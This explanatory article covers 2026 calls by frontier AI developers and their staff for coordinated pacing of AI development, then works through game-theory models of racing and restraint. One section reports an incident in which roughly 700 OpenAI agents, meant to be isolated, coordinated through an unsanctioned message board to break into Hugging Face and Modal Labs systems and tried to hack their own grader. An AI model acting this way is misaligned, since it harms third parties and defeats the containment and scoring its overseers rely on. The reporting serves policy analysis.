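# Biological, geopolitical and economic risks from AI as grounds for collective action by developers

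## Who is calling for joint restraint, and which harms they name

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In 2026, frontier developers included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). These companies are rivals, and their leaders seldom agree in public. But that year the leaders of four of them, along with more than a thousand employees across the industry, argued that AI development may have to slow down by agreement, because no company can realistically slow down alone. Their main fear was losing control of AI systems that increasingly build their own successors. Some of them also named biological weapons, rivalry between great powers and economic disruption.

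In this debate, "pacing" means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping development. A "pause" is a temporary stop to some or all training or release of more capable models. For example, a developer that wants four more months for testing could pace by training its next model on a slower schedule, or pause by stopping the training run for those four months.

Either measure works only while the developer controls the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run and alter it. A company can delay its next open-weight release, but it cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

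### The statements of 2026

Anthropic moved first, publishing *When AI builds itself*, a long post about AI systems that do AI research, on June 4, according to Scientific American. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that they wanted the world to have the option "to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" while social institutions and alignment research (work on making a system's behaviour match what its developers intend) catch up. A pause would require several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, to stop on the same terms and be able to verify that the others had stopped. It would also require agreement in advance on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who judges. No such system existed, but Anthropic expected that if one did, it would slow down or pause when others near the frontier verifiably did so. The company did not offer to stop alone, because it thought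 that would change who leads without starting the wider deliberation it wanted.

On July 28, employees of several frontier developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and 1,224 a day later, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

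The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the first day's list of signatories in *Pacing the Frontier*. Of the 1,134 people on it, 533 worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta; 267 withheld their names. An estimate quoted by thezvi, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, is that nearly 10 per cent of staff had signed at Anthropic, about 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google and DeepMind. Senior people signed at a much higher rate than other staff. The list is therefore good evidence of worry at the top of these companies, but rather poor evidence of what a typical employee thinks.

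In a short statement, the signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities may then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They add that competition discourages each company and each country from slowing down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development, but they do not ask for a slowdown yet. News coverage obscured this distinction. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Some signatories would have liked that. Others, such as Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, wrote that they did not think the current pace was dangerous and wanted only the option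 to slow down.

The third step came on September 12, when Amodei published an essay. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that day's replies. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote within about an hour that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed early in the afternoon, and in the evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details still had to be worked out. In a fuller reply, reproduced by Reece (2026) in *Pacing the frontier*, Altman promised to match Amodei's one firm commitment, which was to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee. All three supported pacing, but none of them named a harm in the quoted replies, so their support is weak evidence of a shared view of the dangers.

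In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) lists the loss of human control over AI, AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological terrorism, and "serious economic disruption". He adds that a commercial race can make all of these worse. He had long thought the case for slowing down was weak, because the models of 2023 were too limited to teach researchers much about alignment. He changed his mind because of AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI and a security incident at OpenAI. Both developments relate to loss of control, not to biology, relations between states or jobs.

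The September essay included a three-step plan for pacing, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with five principles for legislation. In it, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and presents this as a view he has held throughout. That is in tension with his company's June post, which asked for the option of a temporary pause. By the autumn, pacing was the proposal the chief executives supported.

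### Loss of control and the Hugging Face incident

Loss of control means that AI systems act towards ends their developers did not choose, and people can no longer correct them or shut them down. Anthropic describes how automated research could lead to this. Today's models already misbehave, though rarely. If such models design their successors, small faults could carry over and compound from one generation to the next, while the people nominally in charge understand less and less about how each new system was made. Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the end point, where a system designs and develops its own successor without human help.

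Anthropic backed this with figures from its own work. By May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase. The company also repeatedly tests how much its models can speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026; a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. People still set the goals in all this work. Anthropic also reported an eightfold rise in code per engineer, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In June it wrote that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable. By September Amodei was writing that the process had begun across the industry and could move faster than people's ability to understand and control the systems.

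This argument rested on trends until the summer, when a group of OpenAI's agents, programs in which a model carries out long tasks on its own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor for the safety group Redwood Research investigate. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had coordinated the hack over several days through a shared message board that nobody had sanctioned. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), roughly 700 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another took part in the hack and together pursued goals that none could have reached alone.

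Amodei stresses that the targets had nothing to do with the agents' task, and that the agents also tried to hack the "grader", the program that scored their performance. He concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he thinks that within six to twelve months, agents as badly aligned as these but more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast depends on capabilities continuing to improve while alignment does not. The incident itself supports a narrower conclusion, that isolation, a basic safeguard, failed at a leading developer and the agents used that failure to work together. Amodei also reports similar but less severe incidents at other companies, including his own.

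Amodei gives the incident as one of his two reasons. thezvi had thought it premature to force developers to slow down, but wrote afterwards that OpenAI in particular might need to halt and repair its models. The employees' public comments are weaker evidence that the incident changed opinion. Of the 70 that akrolsmir preserved from the first day, only one, by Walker Smith of Meta, mentions Hugging Face, as "a clear and undeniable warning sign". Many more discuss automated research and the speed of progress.

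### Where biology, geopolitics and the economy come in

Loss of control and automated AI research are the leading grounds for joint restraint in the texts from June to September. Biological weapons, instability between great powers and economic disruption are additional grounds, and each text treats them differently.

The employee statement does not name biological, geopolitical or economic risks, and refers only to buying time "to address emerging risks". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose clause-by-clause criticism thezvi reprints, complained that this phrase is ambiguous. A reader may take it to mean models that escape containment, while some signatories mean the end of humanity, with a collapse of biosecurity along the way. thezvi thinks the ambiguity is deliberate and right, since it let people sign without endorsing any one account of the danger. But it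 also means that nobody can cite the thousand-odd signatures as support for restraint on biological, geopolitical or economic grounds, because people could sign whether or not they worried about, say, engineered pandemics.

Anthropic's June post does not mention biological weapons either, but Favaro and Clark do warn of authoritarian surveillance and of influence operations tailored to each individual. They write that it is difficult to predict what happens to the economy "if human labor stops being competitive". They describe geopolitics as a pressure on the people who must decide about safety. In the September essay, Amodei includes biology and the economy in his list of risks but treats geopolitics as a "dilemma" for any slowdown. Berkowitz quotes him as saying that democracies can pace themselves only within the lead that US companies have over China. Amodei again names cyberattacks,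 biological weapons and loss of control at the start of the November essay.

These harms are connected to the leading grounds for restraint because both involve a shortage of time. If AI research speeds up, people who screen for dangerous biology, negotiate between governments or retrain workers will have less time to respond to each new capability. Slowing frontier AI development would help all of them. But extra time helps with nearly any problem, so that alone doesn't make each problem a reason to slow down. Better safeguards or better unemployment insurance might do more, with fewer drawbacks.

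The signatories' comments give some idea of how often people inside the companies link biological risk to coordination unprompted. The sample is small and self-selected, with 70 comments from 1,134 people, all in a personal capacity. Three comments mention biology. Jason Bohrer, a safety researcher at Meta, and Praneet Rathi of Anthropic use the acronyms CBRNE and CBRN, which cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (the E adds explosives). Mathieu Lariviere of Meta writes of the "weaponization of biological and cyber capabilities". All three call for coordination, but none explains why biological misuse in particular would require it.

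Geopolitics comes up more often, nearly always as a cause of haste. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thinks that coordination between American companies is feasible and that an arms race with China is the much larger threat, because states in such a race will accept terrible safety risks. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, expects that no nation would win an international race to the bottom. The signatories disagree about how to deal with China. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing while competitors advance. Michael Thiessen of Google points out that China has indicated a wish to collaborate on safety, and he would take up the offer. Jeff Klingner, also at Google, thinks coordination becomes possible once people in each country see that people in the other also want to slow down. The commenters do not discuss whether advanced AI could itself make war between great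 powers more likely by giving one side a reason to strike early.

A few commenters mention the economy, mostly in passing. Omar Mezenner of Anthropic expects AI to transform every economically valuable domain, with great benefits but also great harm if the change comes too quickly. Nate Kratzer of Meta writes that a collective slowdown would give society more time to deal with "economic and cultural shocks", and Moore says extra time would help people understand economic impacts, among other things. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic includes labour markets, democratic institutions and the environment among the risks, and wants binding regulation of frontier AI because Surraco considers the industry's voluntary commitments insufficient.

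## What turns a risk into a reason for joint action

A danger can be very serious and still give companies no reason to act together. One company may be able to prevent it alone, or the danger may depend so little on what developers do that an agreement between them would change nothing. The 2026 statements mostly call for coordination without showing, for each danger they name, that separate decisions would fail to prevent it.

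"Joint action" here means any measure that several developers take by agreement, from sharing information to pacing. For a risk to justify it, five premises have to hold:

1. Harm: the harm is serious, and AI adds to it.
2. Influence: what developers do changes how likely or how bad the harm is.
3. Failure of separate action: companies that each decide for themselves will not prevent it.
4. Remedy: some feasible joint measure would reduce it at an acceptable cost.
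5. Standing: developers may properly take that measure, given the law and given who else has a claim to decide.

The case for joint action requires all five to be true. If one is false, the risk may still justify something else, such as a new law or more spending by one company, but not an agreement among developers. For example, if a model that anyone can already download gives an attacker all the help that AI can give, the harm is real, but frontier developers have no influence over it because nothing they now agree on would reduce it.

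The premise that separate action will fail is the one people most often assert with a phrase instead of arguing for it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) calls the companies' situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma". It may be one, but separate decisions can also fail in other ways, which need different remedies.

### Externalities and collective-action problems

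An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles with a possible brake fault. Buyers will pay less for a car that endangers them, but the danger to pedestrians costs the company nothing unless a court, a regulator or bad publicity makes it pay. Companies therefore tend to spend too little on preventing the danger to pedestrians.

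A collective-action problem arises when each party's best separate choice leaves all of them worse off than a joint choice would. The standard account is the economist Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which disputes the common assumption that people with a shared interest will naturally act on it. Olson's main example is an industry of many small firms. All of them would like a higher price, which requires the industry to produce less. But each firm gains by selling more at the going price, and a firm that cuts its output alone sells less without stopping the price from falling. The higher price is what Olson calls a collective good, meaning that if one member of the group gets it, nobody can feasibly withhold it from the others. So each firm wants the others to make the cuts. Olson thinks states rely on taxes for the same reason. Even with the help of patriotism, no major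 state in modern history has supported itself on voluntary contributions.

People who enjoy a public good without contributing to it are free riders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the example of air pollution. If I pollute less, neither I nor anyone else notices the difference, so I may as well leave the effort to others, and governments end up passing laws to limit pollution.

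Externalities and collective-action problems can occur together or separately. Askell and colleagues point out that an externality is a collective-action problem for the producers only if the outcome is bad for them too. If factories poison a river that only other people use, the factory owners have no shared interest in stopping. A price war is a collective-action problem for the sellers, who would all be better off if it ended, but their customers would be worse off. Olson makes the same point about tariffs, which are a collective good for the protected industry and a cost to everyone who buys from it. Standing therefore has to be a separate premise, because showing that companies are in a collective-action problem doesn't show that anyone else should want them to solve it.

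Olson is pessimistic about large groups, where nobody notices what one member does. In a group about the size of an oligopoly, an industry with only a few sellers, members do notice, and Olson calls the result "indeterminate" because they may or may not cooperate. The frontier developers are roughly this few, so the theory alone doesn't predict that they will fail. The outcome also depends on what they are trying to agree on. Firms can lobby successfully for a tax cut with only part of the industry taking part, since a firm that stays out takes nothing from the rest. A limit on output usually needs every firm, because one holdout can expand and take the whole benefit, so each firm can demand a lot in return for joining. Shared safety research is like lobbying, but an agreement to pace development is closer to an output limit, since a developer outside it could take customers from those inside.

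### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers below stand for how good each outcome is for each company, with company A's payoff first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. Racing is better by 1 in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by both slowing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection.

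Trust doesn't help here, at least if the companies play only once, because A prefers to race even if it is certain that B will slow down. The payoffs have to change, and a penalty of 1.5 on any company that races would be enough. Racing would then bring 2.5 against a company that slows down, compared with 3 for slowing down, and −0.5 against one that races, compared with 0 for slowing down.

Now suppose that racing alone is dangerous to the company that does it, perhaps because the company would be liable for damage done by a poorly tested model. Say this cuts the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 2 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. A now does better by slowing if B slows (3 against 2), but still does better by racing if B races (1 against 0). This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it is confident that the other will restrain itself too. Both slowing and both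 racing are now stable outcomes, meaning that neither company gains by changing course alone.

If A thinks B will slow with probability p, slowing is worth 3p to A on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Slowing is therefore better for A when p is above one half. Credible information that B has slowed down, such as an outside evaluator's report, may be enough to get A to slow without any penalty. But it has to raise A's confidence above one half, so a report that raises it from 20 to 40 per cent would leave A racing.

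Dasdan (2026) uses the same numbers in *The Tragedy of Productivity* to show how fragile this is. Suppose one company gets only 2 from racing alone, but the other still gets 4. The second company will race whatever the first does. The first knows this and races too, so both are back at 1. Even the least worried company therefore has to fear the danger, not just the more cautious ones.

Repetition makes cooperation easier. Dasdan works out when two companies can sustain restraint if each slows down until it catches the other racing, and then races for good. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a company that cheats gains 1 once and loses 2 in every period after it is caught. If the other side always notices, the arrangement holds as long as companies value the next period at least a third as much as the present one. If the other side notices only one time in ten, they must value it at least five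 sixths as much. This assumes there are no false alarms. So even in a prisoner's dilemma, better monitoring can partly substitute for a penalty.

It is unclear whether AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Dasdan finds it plausible that racing is the better choice whatever rivals do, but does not claim to have established this, and cites a formal model by Abraham and colleagues (2025) in which only some payoffs produce a prisoner's dilemma and the rest produce an assurance game. The companies' own statements don't settle the question either. In June, Anthropic promised to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so, as one would expect from a company in an assurance game. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma gains most when its rivals slow down, so it would have good reason to make the same promise.

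### Three ways separate decisions fail

In a weakest-link problem, the least careful participant determines how well everyone is protected. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, noted that economists usually measure a community's supply of a public good by adding up individual contributions. But sometimes only the smallest contribution counts, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain.

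In theory, free-riding is a milder problem when the smallest contribution determines everyone's protection, because anyone who does less than the others also lowers their own protection. In experiments reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed the prediction that people free-ride least under this rule and most when only the largest contribution counts.

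Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that identical parties can reach the level of effort that is best for all of them, and will do so if one moves first and the others can see it. When the parties differ, however, the one with the least to gain relative to its costs determines the result for everyone. Suppose four developers would each spend 10 on safeguards and a fifth stops at 4. Everyone then gets the protection that 4 buys, and the other four have no reason to spend more. Larger groups do worse because they are more likely to include a party for whom care is very expensive. Varian proposes a legal standard of due care, with any party that falls below it liable for the damage.

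Biological misuse fits this pattern best, because an attacker needs only one model that will help. Grey and Segerie (2025) make the general point in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that strong security at one company gives limited protection if competitors release vulnerable systems. The fit is imperfect, because if the most careful company also has the most capable model, its safeguards keep the best help away from attackers, even if they can get worse help elsewhere.

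A different failure occurs when each advance provokes another. Askell and colleagues describe a race in which one company cuts its spending on safety to move faster, which improves its expected place and worsens everyone else's. The others respond by cutting their own safety spending. The companies end up in roughly the same order as before, but each has built a riskier system. This depends on a large reward for being first, and Askell and colleagues admit there may not be one. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and often come out ahead.

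Whether a risk calls for joint action also depends on the law. Drug companies, like AI companies, want to be first, but they rarely compete by skimping on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is probably because regulation, liability and customers already penalize them for failures. Grey and Segerie argue that AI companies do not yet face comparable pressure. If so, governments could remove much of the problem by creating it, without any agreement among the companies.

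The rivalry between great powers fits this pattern, with states in place of companies. Political scientists call it the security dilemma. A state arms to protect itself, its neighbours feel less safe, and they arm in turn. Dasdan notes that Robert Jervis, who developed the idea in 1978, analysed it both as a prisoner's dilemma and as a stag hunt, which is another name for an assurance game. Developers have some influence over this rivalry, since their models are part of what the states compete over. But governments would also have to show restraint, so an agreement among American companies would leave out some of the necessary parties.

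Costs can also fall on third parties through markets, as in economic disruption. If a developer sells a company a system that does its clerks' work, the developer and the company gain, but the clerks, who took no part in the deal, lose their wages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes more generally that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Lost wages can be all of these. However, some of what workers lose goes to whoever buys the cheaper service, so society as a whole loses less than the workers do.

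This is an externality, but it may not be a collective-action problem for developers. If they all profit from replacing workers, two developers might each get 3 if both race and only 1 if both slow down. They would then prefer to race, and trust or verification would give them no reason to slow down. Taxes, unemployment insurance and labour law would be more natural remedies. Dasdan does model a collective-action problem over working hours, but it is between employers competing for market share, whatever technology they use, rather than between the developers of that technology.

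Developers would share an interest in restraint if they expected the damage to hurt them too, for instance through a public backlash. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that an accident caused by one careless developer could devastate the whole industry, much as Three Mile Island badly damaged nuclear power, yet that developer would bear only part of the loss. To justify joint action on economic grounds, one would have to show that mass job losses threaten developers in a similar way.

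### A harm that one company can prevent alone

The five premises should also rule out some cases, and the Hugging Face incident tests whether they do. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents also hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs.

The harm was real, and OpenAI had considerable influence over it because it built both the agents and the test environment meant to contain them. But better isolation at OpenAI protects Hugging Face from OpenAI's agents whether or not Google or Anthropic improves its own. The harm to Hugging Face, a third party, is an externality that a court or regulator could address by making OpenAI pay. The condition that separate action fails is therefore not met, so this harm alone is no reason for joint action.

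Supporters of pacing could reply that OpenAI's isolation was poor because of competition, since each company in a race cuts its spending on safety. That is a reasonable suspicion, but they would need to show it. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, which it did without an agreement with anyone. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI can slow down alone, because a company that can manage a short pause may not manage one lasting several months.

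### When companies are likely to cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their 2019 paper, an early attempt to apply this theory to AI companies. Cooperation, for them, means keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety while continuing to compete on everything else. They identify five conditions that make it more likely, and all five correspond to quantities in the game above:

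- High trust: each company thinks it likely that the other will cooperate (a higher p).
- Shared upside: mutual restraint is worth a lot (the 3).
- Low exposure: a company that restrains itself alone does not lose much (the 0).
- Low advantage: a company that races alone does not gain much (the 4, or the 2 in the assurance game).
- Shared downside: racing together is bad for both (the 1).

These conditions can partly substitute for one another. In the assurance game, A had to be more than 50 per cent confident that B would slow down. If customers or governments reward a company that slows down alone, raising its payoff from 0 to 0.5, A needs to be only a little over 33 per cent confident. Lowering the payoff of mutual racing from 1 to 0.5 has the same effect. Close competition makes cooperation harder, because two companies that are nearly level have more to gain by cheating and more reason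 to suspect each other.

From this, Askell and colleagues derive four strategies: correct false beliefs about how far companies' interests conflict, collaborate on safety research, open more of the development process to outsiders, and reward high standards. They also look at how industries have regulated themselves. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, a programme of the US chemical industry. This may be because the nuclear programme is not purely voluntary, since the institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the programme and impose real sanctions.

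The paper acknowledges that it simplifies a good deal. It assumes that companies either cooperate or defect, that they do so deliberately, and that each knows exactly what the other is doing. Real companies can cut safety spending slightly, or without foreseeing the consequences, and their rivals may not find out.

Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can adjust their speed continuously. They find that even purely self-interested companies may pace themselves if the risk of a shared disaster is high enough, though hidden capabilities make this harder. In Dasdan's model of unequal companies, one side's caution can be useless. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures since 2019, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little evidence about how well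 these work over the long term.

It is also less certain that competition is the problem. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), competition can create a collective-action problem under some conditions but does not always make AI less safe. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several others compete to sell products built on it. Competition generally leads the sellers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, so an agreement among them to maximise those profits would generally reduce their investment in safety. The provider of the underlying model, however, may invest too little because it does not receive the full value of its safety work.

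## When competing companies would slow down without being made to

Demis Hassabis told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). Their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), works out how large the danger must be, and how quickly each firm must learn what the other is doing, for two firms that care only about profit to slow to a safe pace without enforcement.

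### Two firms and a safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. The safety threshold is the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can cope with, and it rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. Pacing means keeping level with the threshold, which requires advancing at speed g.

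The danger depends only on the more capable firm, and there is none until that firm passes the threshold. After that, a disaster can happen at any time. Its yearly rate, called the hazard, stays the same or rises as the firm gets further ahead of safety. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing models stay risky until safety catches up.

Each firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, even if one of them held back. Lost profits are the only harm from a disaster that the firms take into account.

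In this simplified model, development costs nothing, the firms can't speed up safety research, and both know exactly where the threshold is, which no real developer knows.

### When both firms would rather pace

The comparison is easiest with a constant hazard. Suppose that g is 0.5, α − β is 0.2, and both firms start at the threshold and discount future profits at 0.3 a year. Their profits grow by 20 per cent a year if they race and by 10 per cent if they pace, which means moving at half the speed.

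The value of a growing stream of profit is this year's profit divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. Pacing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1), or 5, times current yearly profit. Racing adds a hazard λ to the discount rate, because the firm may not survive to collect later profits, so it is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.2 + λ) times current yearly profit.

| Hazard per year | Both pace | Both race |
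|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 6.67 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.15 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 2.86 |

Racing has to add a hazard of at least (1 − g)(α − β) a year before both firms would rather pace. This cutoff equals the extra growth that the firms get from racing, so if racing adds ten percentage points of growth a year, the cutoff is a hazard of 0.1 a year.

That threshold is high, since a hazard of 0.1 a year adds up to a 39 per cent chance of disaster within five years. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are only 5 to 10 per cent overall. On the numbers above, two firms that believed those estimates would race. Those numbers are illustrative, however, and if racing added one percentage point of growth instead of ten, a hazard of 0.01 would be enough to make them slow down.

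This calculation compares joint payoffs, which is not enough to establish an equilibrium, or stable outcome. As in a prisoner's dilemma, both firms may prefer mutual restraint and still race.

### Only racing, both, or only pacing

To find the equilibria we also need α and β separately. Let α be 0.4 and β be 0.2. The results that Fudenberg and Koh prove then divide the possible hazards into three regions:

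- Below 0.1, only racing is stable. A firm that races is sure of at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does, and here that is more than pacing offers.
- Between 0.1 and 0.2, both racing and pacing are stable. The upper limit is (1 − g)α.
- Above 0.2, pacing is stable and perpetual racing is not.

In the middle region, pacing and racing are both stable. A firm that is pacing doesn't speed up because it knows its rival would see this and race too, leaving it with the lower payoff from joint racing. But if its rival is set on racing, a firm that slows down gets a short period of safety and loses its lead. In one of the paper's examples, a firm slightly ahead earns 0.3396 by slowing until its rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing at once. That difference of about 1.5 per cent is enough to keep both firms racing. The outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, as in an assurance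 game.

When the hazard is above 0.2, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never will. The danger comes only from the more capable firm, so a leader that drops back to the threshold is safe until the follower catches up. With the hazard this high, those safe months are worth more than the lead it gives up.

Even then, firms that would have paced early on may refuse to do so later. Once they are far beyond the threshold, they would have to forgo growth for a long time while safety caught up, and the danger would continue in the meantime. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.15, the paper's formulas imply that two evenly matched firms prefer to keep racing once safety would need more than about a year to catch up, a point they would reach after about a year of racing. With a hazard of 0.25, they would reach the point where they prefer to keep racing after about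 two years.

Faster safety progress makes pacing more likely, because firms then give up less growth by pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the two cutoffs fall by half, to 0.05 and 0.1. Safety research can make companies more willing to slow down, as well as making their models safer. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

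Impatience has the opposite effect. A firm that discounts the future heavily gives little weight to the later years of a race, when the hazard is highest. A company that needs to impress investors this year may do this. If the hazard is constant instead, the discount rate doesn't change the cutoffs.

### What happens when capabilities are hidden

In the analysis so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. In practice, developers use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. The rival sees the model only on deployment, which is also when the model starts to earn money and create risk.

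A firm can now race in secret for the whole length of the lag. Suppose the lag is six months and g is 0.5. By the time the rival finds out, the cheat is three months of full-speed work ahead. The rival can start racing too, but it can't catch up with a firm also moving at full speed, so the cheat keeps its advantage until a disaster happens.

Below the lower cutoff, pacing is impossible with or without a lag. Between the cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is shorter than a critical length. With the values of α and β above, the paper's formula gives a critical lag of about three years at a hazard of 0.15, thirteen months at 0.12 and six months at 0.11. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the firms only slightly prefer pacing. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. But whenever there is a lag, joint racing is also an equilibrium, however high the hazard, at least under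 the weaker definition of equilibrium the paper uses here.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through embedded evaluators. But the time a rival has to respond to a secret advance may shrink over time, as *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds in its model of restraint between countries. A reporting delay that is harmless at the start of an agreement could therefore break it later.

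Faster information does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* considers two firms that can never restart once they stop, and the danger ends only when both have stopped. If information travels slowly, the first to stop falls behind while the danger continues, so both may race until disaster is certain. If it travels fast enough, both eventually stop, but each wants the other to stop first and waits for proof that it has.

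The outcome also depends on trust, because each firm in that model suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If the suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At moderate levels of trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race until disaster. Faster detection can then make things worse before it makes them better. At first, it means a firm loses little by waiting for proof, so an immediate joint stop no longer holds. Stopping first becomes safe only when detection is faster still.

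### An earlier model in which information is dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) were much more pessimistic about information in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams compete in a single race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

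Teams also differ from Fudenberg and Koh's firms in how much they mind losing. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or full safety if that exceeds 1.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, both teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5, both choose full safety and the chance of disaster is zero. But if two teams with an enmity of 1 can see each other's capabilities, the chance rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader that knows its rival is close behind has to cut its safety to stay in front.

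This result is compatible with the apparently opposite one on hidden capabilities, because the two involve different information, used in different ways. Armstrong and colleagues' teams learn how close the race is and then make one choice, with no chance to respond to each other afterward. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has sped up, and can speed up in return. It seems to follow that an outside evaluator would help most by reporting whether each company is keeping to a promised pace, and could do harm by revealing that two companies are nearly level. In practice it may be hard to report one without the other. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy can undermine the trust that an agreement needs.

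### Models in which firms race anyway

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a bigger danger makes restraint easier, but Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of the danger makes no difference. Tan's two players are already in a race and are deciding whether to deploy artificial general intelligence first. If the system is misaligned, both suffer equally, whoever deployed it.

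Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, and there is an even chance that the system is safe. If it is unsafe, each player loses 1,000 in the resulting disaster. Going first is then worth 50 − 500 − 10, or −460, while waiting as the other player goes first is worth −500. Going first is better by 40, and this would be true even if each player stood to lose a million, because the expected loss from disaster is the same either way. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

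The incentive to go first can grow if a developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If it gives the rival's system only a 40 per cent chance of being safe, waiting carries an expected loss of 600, and the advantage of going first rises from 40 to 140. This incentive grows with the size of the disaster, so the most worried developer may have the most reason to hurry.

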